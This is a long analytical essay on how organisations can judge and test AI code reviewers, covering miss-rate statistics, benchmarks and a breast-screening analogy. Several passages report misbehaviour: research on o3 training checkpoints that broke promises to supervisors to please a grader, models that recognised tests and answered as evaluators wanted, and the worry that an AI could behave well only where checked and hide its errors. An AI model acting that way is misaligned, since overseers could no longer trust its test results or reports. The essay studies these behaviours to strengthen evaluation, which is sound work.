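Teams also judge a reviewer informally by watching it work. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people do this with models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

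For most random pairs of questions, seeing how the AI answered one changed nobody's estimate of how it would do on the other, since a right answer about a television comedy is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. When people did revise their estimates, the revisions were regular enough for a small language model to predict. People seemed to reason about the AI much as they would about a person, so when it failed an easy question, they expected it to do worse on hard ones.

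Vafa and colleagues compared these expectations with the actual performance of eight models. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, a person should use the model only when they are more than α/(1 + α) confident in it. When the harm and good are equal, the threshold is 50%, and people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best of the eight, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When the harm is 99 times the good, the threshold is 99%, and their expectations fitted GPT-4 worst, with a score of 0.379, against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model.

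That gap is small and all eight models are old, so the result is only suggestive, but the mechanism is plausible. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. The second model is more capable, but people who see it solve an advanced problem will trust it with the basic ones too, while they will give the first model only arithmetic, where it never fails. Software teams run the same risk when a tool finds a subtle concurrency bug. They may stop looking for missing input checks, assuming the tool would catch them, as any person able to find the concurrency bug would.

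### Seniority without memory

Years of experience predicted little about how well human reviewers did, but experience with the particular code did help. An engineer who has worked on a payment system for six years remembers which harmless-looking change took it down in the second year. Her employer has also had six years to see how good her reviews are, and could have stopped asking for them if they were poor.

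A model has no time served in this sense. It may have absorbed more published bug reports than any engineer could read, but it starts each review with no memory of the organisation's own failures unless someone supplies one. Teams can do that with written instructions, a searchable file of past incidents, or a memory feature if the product has one. But they have to write the lessons down first, and much of what a senior engineer knows about a system has never been written down. Anything they add also changes the model's configuration, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

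A human reviewer's track record grows with time served, but the model version with the longest record is usually the oldest one available, and a newer version with no record is often better. An organisation that insisted on experience would therefore tend to choose weaker AI reviewers.

### One record, thousands of copies

A person's track record is evidence about their next review because the same person will do it. For an AI reviewer, the equivalent of the person is the configuration, meaning the model and its instructions, tools and level of effort. A record kept under a product name such as "Copilot" or "Claude" is too broad, because two teams may configure the same product differently and a vendor can replace the underlying model without renaming the product.

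Every copy of a model in the same configuration has the same weaknesses. Suppose developers on 50 teams each make the same time-zone mistake. If 50 different people review the changes, each with an independent 10% chance of missing the mistake, about five mistakes will get through, and the chance of all 50 getting through is practically zero. Now suppose one model reviews all 50 changes, and there is a 10% chance that it always misses this mistake and a 90% chance that it always catches it. The expected number that get through is still five, but there is now a 10% chance that all 50 do.

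A model's errors are more concentrated than those of human reviewers, although people trained in the same way share blind spots and a model may catch a fault in one file and miss it in another. This concentration matters most when many small failures are tolerable but one large one is not. An attacker who discovers a model's blind spot can also use it against every team that relies on that model.

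The same concentration makes the record easier to learn from. A defect that the model misses for one team is a warning to all 50, and a correction protects all of them at once, whereas one person's mistake is little evidence about a colleague's work. A widely used model also completes more reviews in a day than a person does in a career. Those reviews would make an excellent track record if somebody checked the ones that reported no defects.

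### A reputation that belongs to someone else

Reputation keeps a reviewer careful only if the reviewer has enough future profit to lose. An AI model earns no profit, but its developer does. The developer also decides how much computing each review gets, which is the closest equivalent to a human reviewer's choice between reading a paper and skimming it.

V is enormous for a large developer, so its concern for its reputation is a safeguard against failures that customers notice. Customers don't notice most missed defects, so the same concern favours reviews that look good to readers.

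Names are also easy to replace. In *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed what happens when people online can drop a bad name and return under a new one. The most they can lose is the difference between how others treat a member in good standing and how they treat a stranger. Cooperation can still survive if newcomers must "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have a record. This penalizes honest newcomers too, but Friedman and Resnick proved that in their setting no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation. They suggested charging entry fees or issuing free identities that nobody can replace.

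In the earlier example, skimming saved $80 but cost a reviewer with $20,000 of future profit an expected $300. If that reviewer could start again under a new name and still earn $15,000, only $5,000 would be at stake. The expected loss would fall to $75, which is less than the $80 saved, so skimming would pay.

A developer can retire a version with a poor record and sell its successor under a new name, and a small firm can put its own brand on somebody else's model. The motive is often innocent. Unlike a person with a new pseudonym, a new version may be a better reviewer, in which case the old record would make it look worse than it is. Customers can't tell from a new name whether the reviewer has improved, so it makes sense to judge the developer, which can't easily change its identity, by its record, and to give each new version authority only as it proves reliable.

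### Training in place of a career

A model has no salary, licence or career to lose, so a customer can't make it more careful by threatening consequences. Training does give it tendencies, though. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model could learn to do the work well or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour would look the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards good work.

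Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the two preferences are swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

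They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. A model that followed its developer's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader during training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also sided more with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the pattern changed comparatively little.

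These versions had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend also varied from test to test, and none of the tasks involved reviewing code. Still, the experiment suggests that a model's incentives come from its training. A change in incentives like the one that made auditors in Gujarat more accurate would therefore have to happen there. Vendors rarely publish what they reward in training, but if the grader gave credit for comments that developers liked and never checked for missed defects, the model would have learned to please developers.

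Reward-seeking also weakens tests, the most obvious substitute for a credential. A model that acts on what it expects a grader to reward may do well when it detects a test and worse when nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised they were being tested and chose the answer they expected the evaluators to want. Human reviewers also behave better when observed, but they usually know that a colleague might later discover a careless approval. Whether a similar prospect affects a model in routine use depends on its training, which the customer can't see.

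### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who distrust AI reviewers often call them unpredictable, which can mean that a model gives different verdicts on the same input, that its skill varies between similar tasks, or that irrelevant wording affects its answers. A model can have any one of these faults without the others, and each fault needs a different remedy.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured all three to some extent. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on 165 questions that required research with web pages and files, and on 26 airline customer service tasks. Neither test involves code review, so the figures show what kinds of variation to expect from a model but can't replace a reviewer's own results.

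Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ran every task five times to see whether a model repeats itself. If a share p of the runs succeeds, the task's consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when all runs agree and 0 for an even split. Average consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is 0.625 × (1 − consistency), so two runs of the same task ended differently between 8% and 28% of the time. The results varied even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words wherever they could. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group calculations, and the grouping can depend on how many other customers are using the server.

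Greater ability brought only slightly more consistency. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 60.3% of the time with a consistency of 0.795, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its successor, GPT-5.5, succeeded 79.5% of the time with a consistency of 0.829, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. A model can also be consistently wrong. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, has a consistency of 0.761 but a success rate of 20.5% in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, because it mostly fails the same tasks every time.

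People contradict themselves too, and Rabanser and colleagues had no human comparison. But a model's inconsistency is easier to exploit, because a human colleague would notice being asked the same question five times. If a model misses a certain defect in one run out of ten, an author who dislikes the verdict and can request up to five reviews has a 41% chance of getting at least one report that misses the defect.

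Uneven skill is a different problem, because repeating the review may only repeat the mistake. Uneven skill would do little harm if the model's confidence ratings showed which answers were doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues had each model rate its confidence after every task, then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Random ratings would give 0.5, and the models' averages on the tracker run from 0.54 to 0.75. Newer models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but that alone doesn't identify the doubtful answers. A reviewer that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but its correct and incorrect verdicts get the same rating.

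To test the effect of wording, the researchers had another model rephrase each instruction in five ways that kept the meaning, with typing errors and abbreviations like those in real messages. On average, the most sensitive model kept 76% of its original accuracy and the least sensitive kept 96%. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 kept 87% and GPT-5.5 lost nothing, so this fault may be disappearing for simple, structured work. Several models still lost much more on the research questions, where a slightly different reading can change the course of the whole search. In code review, the reviewer usually reads the author's description of the change, so two authors who submit the same faulty code might get different verdicts because one describes it better.

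### What people cannot offer

An organisation can measure a model's error rate far more precisely than it could ever measure an employee's. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* needed years to collect twenty scored reviews from a typical referee, but a team can run a model on a thousand defective changes in a day or two. If the model misses about 10% of them, the margin of error is roughly two percentage points, compared with 13 points for a person with the same miss rate tested on twenty. No employee would agree to do a thousand test reviews, and the quality of their reviews would decline along the way if they did.

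A model doesn't tire in that way. As long as nobody changes the configuration, its thousandth review of the day should be as careful as its first. It has no friends on the team, and it doesn't approve a change quickly in the hope of a quick approval in return. An organisation that runs the model on its own computers can also keep it unchanged, and so still be using the version it tested a year later. If the vendor hosts the model, the organisation can do this only for as long as the vendor keeps that version available.

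A model's greatest advantage over a human reviewer may be that its reviews can be replayed. When a human reviewer misses a defect, the team can ask her what went wrong, but she now knows about the defect and may not remember what she was thinking. A team can give a model the same change fifty times with no trace of the earlier review. If the model misses the defect in five of those runs, the original failure was partly bad luck, and if it misses it every time, the team has found a blind spot. The team can then rename a variable or shorten the description and see whether the verdict changes. Rounding differences mean that a replay won't always reproduce the original run exactly, but a pattern over fifty runs is more informative than one exact copy.

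### How developers have responded

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries how they judge code changes written by people and by AI. Of these, 64.9% said they start with less trust in the AI's changes, 24.3% reported the same trust and 10.9% reported more. More experience of reviewing AI-written changes went with only a slightly smaller gap. Respondents also ticked the cues that shape their initial trust:

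| Cue | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Author's track record | 77.9% | not asked |
| Familiarity with that part of the code (the author's or the prompter's) | 72.5% | 44.1% |
| Author's experience | 59.6% | not asked |
| Expertise of the person prompting the AI | not asked | 57.5% |
| Size of the change | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| Reputation of the AI tool | not asked | 32.3% |

With no track record to consult, most respondents looked for a person behind the AI, and far fewer relied on the tool's own name. They also reported doing more of the checking that credentials would otherwise save them. For AI changes, 55.2% said their own reasoning through the critical cases most often convinced them to approve, compared with 28.5% for human changes. The share relying mainly on tests was 23.8% for AI changes and 41.0% for human ones. If they couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 43.9% would block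 an AI's change, while 19.4% would block a person's.

Such answers are self-reports. Rahman and colleagues mention an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as coming from a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, though they accepted more faulty revisions when the code was complex.

The survey also concerns AI as an author, and the results may not carry over to AI as a reviewer. Code written by an AI still has to be reviewed, but an AI's approval may be the last check before the code goes live, which would justify more suspicion. However, a report that finds no problems gives people nothing to examine, so there is no easy equivalent to reviewers' habit of reasoning through the critical cases. There is also no exact counterpart to the person who prompts an AI author. The closest is whoever configured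 the AI reviewer, perhaps months earlier and for a different team.

A smaller study by Alami and colleagues does concern AI reviewers. They interviewed 16 software engineers and ran simulated reviews with groups of them. In ordinary peer review, responsibility for a change becomes partly collective, because the colleague who approves it shares the blame if it fails and may later need a review in return. This mutual obligation broke down when a language model did the reviewing.

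## Testing an AI reviewer on known defects

An organisation can estimate an AI reviewer's miss rate before relying on it by giving it changes with known defects and counting how many it approves. The accumulated results are the reviewer's evaluation history.

Journals tested human reviewers on known defects long before anyone tested AI reviewers this way. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues took three papers that a journal had already accepted, added nine major and five minor errors to each, and sent them to more than 600 reviewers at the *BMJ*. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers and peer review, reports that the reviewers found on average between 2.58 and 3 of the nine major errors in a paper, missing about 70%. Training them beforehand made little difference.

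Missing about 70% of the errors doesn't mean passing 70% of the papers, because finding one major error is enough to stop a paper. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each error, only about 5% of reviewers would have found none. The real share was probably higher, since reviewers' scores varied more than independent chances would produce. A test of clean reports is easier to interpret when each item has one serious defect, because the share of defects missed then equals the share of defective items passed.

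### Choosing the cases

The team first has to decide which defects the reviewer should stop. "Serious" needs a definition that two people would apply the same way, such as "a fault that would make the team revert the change".

An answer key can be wrong even when its makers are careful. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to Django, a Python framework for building websites. AI agents had written the changes, and all 90 passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. The researchers identified most of the wrong changes by running stricter tests. When they rechecked the labels after the reviews, they changed 11 of the 90. In seven cases the stricter test had required a detail, such as the wording of a message, that nobody had asked for. The corrected key listed 55 changes as wrong and 35 as correct.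 But a model that examined those 55 judged that in 32 of them the original request didn't require the behaviour the test checked. If that is right, some of the reviewers' apparent misses were reasonable approvals.

Shen and colleagues rechecked every label, including those the reviewers had agreed with. Rechecking only the disagreements would have biased the result, because each correction could only have improved a reviewer's score.

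The organisation's own escaped defects are the most realistic cases. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe a way to recover them. They start from a bug fix, use the code's history to find the pull request that introduced the faulty lines, and give that pull request to the reviewer. They discard bugs that a model classifies as impossible to spot from the code and those they can't trace to exactly one pull request. Of 500 bugs, 174 remained, so a team needs many past bugs to build a modest test. The filter may also remove some defects that a good human reviewer would have caught.

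If the team reviewed its code at the time, its escaped defects are all ones that the original reviewers missed, so a test built only from them can't show whether the AI misses things people reliably catch. Old review comments describe only defects that a person caught, so testing on them alone can't show whether the AI finds things people overlook. It makes sense to use both and report the results separately.

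Neither source contains the rare, expensive faults that the organisation hasn't suffered yet, so the team has to seed them. One way is to take a sound change and remove an important part, such as the check that a customer owns the record she is deleting.

The set also needs changes without defects, or a reviewer that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Repaired versions of the defective changes work well, because each pair differs only in the defect. The proportion of defective changes doesn't have to match real life, since the team calculates the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately.

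### Running the reviewer and the people it would replace

The team should test the exact configuration it plans to use, because small differences can change the results a lot. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the largest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. The instructions matter too. *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) reports that a model called Luna did worse than expected with minimal instructions on a benchmark at the software company LangChain, which is separate from GitHub's benchmark of the same name. With more effort and a prompt that told it to trace how the rest of the system depended on each change, Luna outscored two models that were still using the original setup.

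Extra information can help or hurt an AI reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code. But Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, found that all eight models he tested got worse as he gave them more of the surrounding code. This may be because OpenAI's reviewer could look up what it needed, while Kumar's models received a fixed set of code. A team that tests a reviewer under one of these arrangements learns little about how it will perform under the other.

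Each case should run several times, to distinguish defects the reviewer consistently misses from those it misses by chance. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort and got the same verdict every time, but with a sample that small, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as about 16%. Reviewing fifty defects five times each makes the result for each defect more precise but doesn't increase the number of defects tested.

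Human reviewers should then work through the same cases in their usual time. A 45% miss rate for the AI would be alarming if the human reviewers miss 10% of the same defects, but attractive if they miss 70%, as the *BMJ*'s reviewers did.

People tend to miss more defects when defects are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for objects in pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test full of defects therefore tends to overstate how well people do in ordinary work. The proportion of defects shouldn't affect a model in the same way if the team runs each case in a fresh session.

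When two reviewers see the same cases, only the cases on which they disagree help tell them apart. Opus at high effort rejected 13 wrong changes that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted one that it had rejected at low effort. If effort made no difference, a split this lopsided in favor of high effort would happen less than once in a thousand experiments. The same method can compare a model with a colleague.

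### How many cases are enough

Suppose the reviewer catches every defect in the test. That doesn't prove its miss rate is zero, because a reviewer that misses 2% of defects will often get through fifty without a miss. If the true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

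m = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

If a reviewer catches all n known defects, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 defective cases without a miss, and below 1% takes 299. Allowing one miss raises these numbers to 93 and 473. The team has to set the number of cases and allowed misses beforehand, because if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, it may get a good result by luck.

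The size of the test should depend on how common defects are in the material being reviewed. Suppose a reviewer has a false alarm rate of 5%, and a team wants fewer than 0.5% of the changes it passes to be defective. If 10% of all changes are defective, the miss rate has to be below 4.3%, which takes 69 cases without a miss to show. If only 1% are defective, the miss rate can be as high as 47%, which takes only five cases without a miss. Those five cases wouldn't show that the reviewer is good enough for riskier changes.

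Estimating the miss rate of a reviewer that misses a lot also takes a reasonably large test. Opus at high effort missed 25 of 55 wrong changes, or 45%, with a 95% interval of about 33% to 58%.

All these figures assume that the cases are independent, and seeded defects often aren't. A team may write 30 templates, such as "remove the permission check", and make ten variants of each by changing names and files. A reviewer that catches one variant will probably catch the others. If k is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template, n cases are worth roughly

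n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 defects, ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.5, that is 300 / 5.5, or about 55. A perfect score would then show only that the miss rate is below about 5%, instead of 1%.

Adding more variants hardly helps. A hundred variants of each template would make 3,000 cases worth about 59 independent ones, and no number of variants could raise the total above 60. Thirty new templates with ten variants each would raise it to about 109. It is therefore better to think of different ways for the code to fail than to generate more examples of the same failure. The team also has to estimate the correlation from its own results, because nobody knows it in advance.

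### Why precision is the wrong target

Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of real defects that it finds. If each item has one defect and the reviewer passes an item whenever it misses the defect, recall is 1 − m.

Like GitHub, OpenAI puts precision first. Trębacz and colleagues write that it accepted modestly lower recall in return for findings that people trust. Their reviewer should raise a finding when the following is as large as possible:

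P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The formula makes sense for deciding whether to post a comment, but it includes no penalty for a defect the reviewer leaves out, which is the risk in relying on a clean report. If a reviewer suspects a serious fault but is only 30% sure, staying silent may spare the developer a wasted half-hour. But if the team takes the silence as approval, it never learns of the suspected fault, which was the most useful thing the reviewer had to report.

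In an extreme case, Pereira and colleagues found that about 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Developers would probably still like the tool. But if 10% of changes are defective, and a review counts as clean whenever it doesn't mention the known defect, a clean review lowers the risk of a defect from 10% to 9.3% at best.

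The same model can handle both comments and approval if it is given different instructions. OpenAI found that it could steer its reviewer from reporting only the most certain, critical faults to sharing as many findings as possible. It already prefers too many alarms to too few in the automated checks it uses while training models to write code. A team could run a less sensitive configuration for comments and a more sensitive one for approval, then test the one that approves.

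Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. They admit that their recall test contains only problems people had already identified, so it can't measure how many other problems the reviewer missed.

### Letting the reviewer say it could not tell

A reviewer that must choose between "clean" and "defective" has to guess when evidence is missing, for instance when a change depends on a service whose code it can't see. A third verdict, "could not determine", lets the team send such changes to a person.

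Suppose a test has 200 defective changes and 800 sound ones. With three verdicts available, the reviewer's results are:

| Verdict | Defective changes | Sound changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defect found | 120 | 40 |
| Could not determine | 60 | 80 |
| Clean | 20 | 680 |

The reviewer passes 10% of the defective changes as clean. If it had to guess, and called half of the undetermined changes clean, it would pass 25%. Where 10% of all changes are defective, 1.3% of the changes it passed would have a defect with the "undetermined" verdict available, and 3% without it. However, people have to check the 140 undetermined changes, 80 of which are fine. Test results have to include the undetermined share alongside the miss rate, because a reviewer could get a miss rate of zero by marking every change undetermined.

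Models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November 2026 rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a late October rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

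Astra also has more factual knowledge than almost any other model, so it needs to guess less often. A tendency to guess at facts may not carry over to code, where a reviewer can often check by running code. The figures are still a reason to test the third verdict, "could not determine", before depending on it. A team can do that with cases that nobody could settle from the material provided, where that verdict is the only right answer.

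An AI reviewer can also describe a defect and still accept the change. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the models accepted wrong changes 290 times, and 111 of those reviews described the defect that made the change wrong. The models may have treated the defect as unimportant or outside the request. A team that scores only verdicts would count these as missed defects and might respond by raising the reviewer's effort or giving it more context, when clearer instructions about what should block a change might work better.

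Whenever a model answered without reasoning first, it approved the change. At low effort, Opus approved 18 changes this way, and six of those approvals were wrong. The smaller models sometimes returned no readable verdict. The approval system should treat an unreadable verdict as undetermined, and perhaps also an approval given without reasoning.

### What current benchmarks report

Recent benchmarks agree that AI code reviewers miss most of the defects they are tested on, though they measure somewhat different things:

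| Benchmark | Source of the known defects | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | 174 past bugs, traced to the change that introduced them | 8.1% for Gemini Code Assist, about 33% for the best systems |
| Kumar | Issues that human reviewers raised in 350 pull requests | 15–31% |
| Hollon | 64 issues that trusted reviewers raised at LangChain | About 30% for the best runs |
| Shen and colleagues | 55 wrong changes that passed ordinary tests | 22–55%, depending on model and effort |

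Only Shen and colleagues tested models from the latest generation, and their figures are the best. They also used the most lenient count, treating any rejection of a wrong change as a catch, whatever the reason. Two of the three authors work at Trust My Bot, which makes software that uses an AI reviewer to approve changes, so they had no obvious reason to make such reviewers look bad.

Kumar's data don't quite support his conclusion that AI review is far below the level of human experts. The answer key consists of what human reviewers raised, so those reviewers automatically score 100%. On Pereira and colleagues' bugs, the reviewers of the original changes would score close to zero, also because of how the test set was built. A fair comparison needs people who haven't seen the cases before.

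The benchmarks also cover a narrow range of code. Shen and colleagues used only Django, and Pereira and colleagues used only Python cases. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tests reviews with several rounds of comments and corrections, found that most models caught noticeably fewer defects in TypeScript and C#. These benchmarks are therefore probably too optimistic for a bank with twenty-year-old C# code.

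Vendors' own tests deserve more suspicion. According to DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, Greptile, a code review company, reported catching 82% of the bugs in a 50-case test it designed itself. A rival then tested Greptile on the same five projects and found that it caught 45%. With 50 cases, chance could move a true rate of 82% by about ten points, but not by 37. DeepSource also sells code review, so it has a stake in the comparison, but both figures come from other companies' tests.

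Shen and colleagues estimate that when a change passes review by Opus at high effort, the chance that it is wrong falls from 16.7% to 8.8%. That is a useful reduction for about 12 cents a review, but changes that pass still need checking. A team can use a published benchmark to decide which products to try, but it has to measure the miss rate it uses for its own approvals on its own code.

### What spoils a test

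The model may have seen the answers in training, since public bugs and their fixes are all over the internet, where training data largely comes from. To measure this, Shen and colleagues gave Opus only the description of each problem and asked it to write the official fix. Opus reproduced 67% of the changed lines that it couldn't have copied from the description, and for 38 of 67 problems it reproduced all such lines.

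The model's reviews were worse when it knew more of the fix. At high effort, Opus accepted 57% of the wrong changes when it knew the whole fix and 31% when it knew only part. It may have approved changes because they resembled the fix it remembered, without checking whether they worked, or the well-known problems may have been harder. Either way, a score on famous public bugs is a poor guide to how well the model will review new private code. Private defects and bugs found after the model's training ended are safer tests.

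A reviewer with internet access can look up the fix during the test. Shen and colleagues prevented this by running the tests in sealed containers that could connect only to the model. But if the reviewer will have internet access in real use, the sealed test covers a different configuration from the one being deployed. Private cases avoid this problem too, since their fixes aren't online.

Seeded defects may also be unlike real ones. People who plant defects tend to change something small and visible, such as making a comparison off by one. Real defects are often omissions, or lines that look correct unless the reviewer knows how another part of the system uses them. In one of Hollon's cases, a rewritten feature silently lost a filter that the old version had. A reviewer can notice this only by comparing the two versions. One simple check is to compare the reviewer's catch rates on seeded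 and escaped defects. If it catches 90% of the seeded defects and 30% of the escaped ones, the seeded ones are probably too easy.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The best defence is to make test cases look like ordinary work, with the same kind of descriptions, the same route into the system and no telltale file names. The team can check this by mixing test cases with real changes and asking another model to pick out the test cases. If it does no better than chance, the reviewer probably can't recognise them either. Some teams may also put seeded defects in the live queue, provided something reliably stops them from being merged.

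Results on ordinary submissions also don't cover people who are deliberately trying to get a defect through.

### Breast screening, from test set to trial

Breast screening has the most complete version of this process. A mammogram reader who finds nothing suspicious gives a clean report and sends the woman home until the next round, with serious consequences if the report is wrong. Every reader in the British screening programme has to take part in PERFORMS, which tests them on difficult cases with known outcomes. Biopsies confirm the cancers, and a normal result three years later confirms the healthy cases.

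Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, gave the same 600 cases to Lunit Insight MMG, a commercial AI that had never had access to them. They compared its results with those of 1,258 human readers. In all there were 1,200 breasts, 318 of them with cancer:

| | Average human reader | AI at its recommended setting |
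|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 12.5% | 11.3% |
| False alarm rate | 20.8% | 12.6% |
| Miss rate when the reader must also mark the right place | 16.8% | 12.5% |

The difference between 12.5% and 11.3% could easily be due to chance, so at this setting the AI's clear advantage was in false alarms. When Taib and colleagues lowered the AI's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as people did, its miss rate fell to 7.9%. Matching false alarms in this way is the right way to compare two reviewers that differ in caution, but code review benchmarks seldom do it.

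The last row of the table shows that reviewers sometimes reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, for instance by sending a woman with cancer for further tests because of a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. She benefits, but only by luck, which can't be counted on next time. Shen and colleagues found something similar in code. Of 205 rejections of wrong changes, 146 cited the tested defect, 23 cited part of it and 36 cited something else, though some of those 36 also described real defects.

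Lunit paid for the study, although Taib and colleagues say the company had no part in producing it. A test like this one, made of difficult cases, more than a quarter of them cancers, does predict at least roughly how well people perform in ordinary screening. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared the test scores of 447 readers with three years of their real work. Readers who caught many cancers in practice had higher test scores than those who caught few and raised many false alarms. We can't assume the same of an AI, because its mistakes may not cluster the way people's do.

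A randomised trial can answer the question directly. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two, and helped them spot suspicious areas.

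The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clean screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next one. They are the medical equivalent of escaped defects. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial didn't show that AI support reduced interval cancers. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if they could rule out a 20% increase in these cancers, and they narrowly could.

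The AI-supported group did have a lower miss rate, 19.5% against 26.2%, with a false alarm rate of 1.5% in both groups. Gommers and colleagues had to calculate the miss rate by dividing interval cancers by all the cancers found at screening or afterwards. The figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and less from having fewer turn up later. Some of the extra cancers might have stayed hidden for years or never caused harm, and others may have been dangerous cancers that the AI helped to find early. Longer follow-up would help to tell them apart.

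Software teams face the same difficulty. If a new reviewer finds many more defects but the number found after release hardly changes, the extra defects may be ones that would never have mattered.

False alarm rates can also be much higher on a test than in practice. Human readers wrongly flagged about 21% of the healthy breasts in PERFORMS, but the Swedish programme wrongly recalled only 1.5% of healthy women. The countries and procedures differ, but much of the gap must come from the difficulty of the test cases. A test set is good for comparing reviewers and finding their weaknesses, but their actual error rates have to be measured in real work.

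At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports using AI only to decide how much human attention a case gets. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that this use alone cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial did not test whether AI could clear a mammogram without a radiologist.

### When nobody has the answer key

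All of this requires somebody to know the right answer eventually, but for some reviews nobody does. For example, when an AI reports that another AI system is safe to release, any dangerous behaviour might appear only in situations that developers can't safely create, or only once the system is powerful enough to do serious harm. Waiting for missed defects to show up after release would be too dangerous.

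In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith writes about using AI for alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. He thinks experiments are easier to check than conceptual arguments, such as an argument that a training method will still work on much more capable systems. Experts can disagree about such arguments for years. He also distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. People who can't tell whether an argument is right may still be able to learn whether the AI that made it reasons carefully on other tasks and has no hidden aim.

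Josh Clymer's *How Might We Safely Pass the Buck to AI?* (2025) is more optimistic. He argues that people can hand safety work to AI agents once the agents are about as capable and trustworthy as the human researchers they replace, even if the agents haven't solved every safety problem. This standard compares agents with humans rather than with known correct answers, which seems reasonable because human researchers can't prove that a system is safe either. Developers would test the agents on questions whose answers they can check, then look for evidence that the agents behave as well on the rest.

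Both essays depend on that last step. People routinely take it with human experts, and it usually works because people who are careful on one task tend to be careful on others. That is less certain for a model, whose skill may be uneven and which may have learned to behave well only where someone can check. Carlsmith worries particularly about an AI that deliberately behaves well only where it can be checked, because it could put its errors where nobody would find them. No number of checkable questions can rule this out, although research into how models work internally might help.

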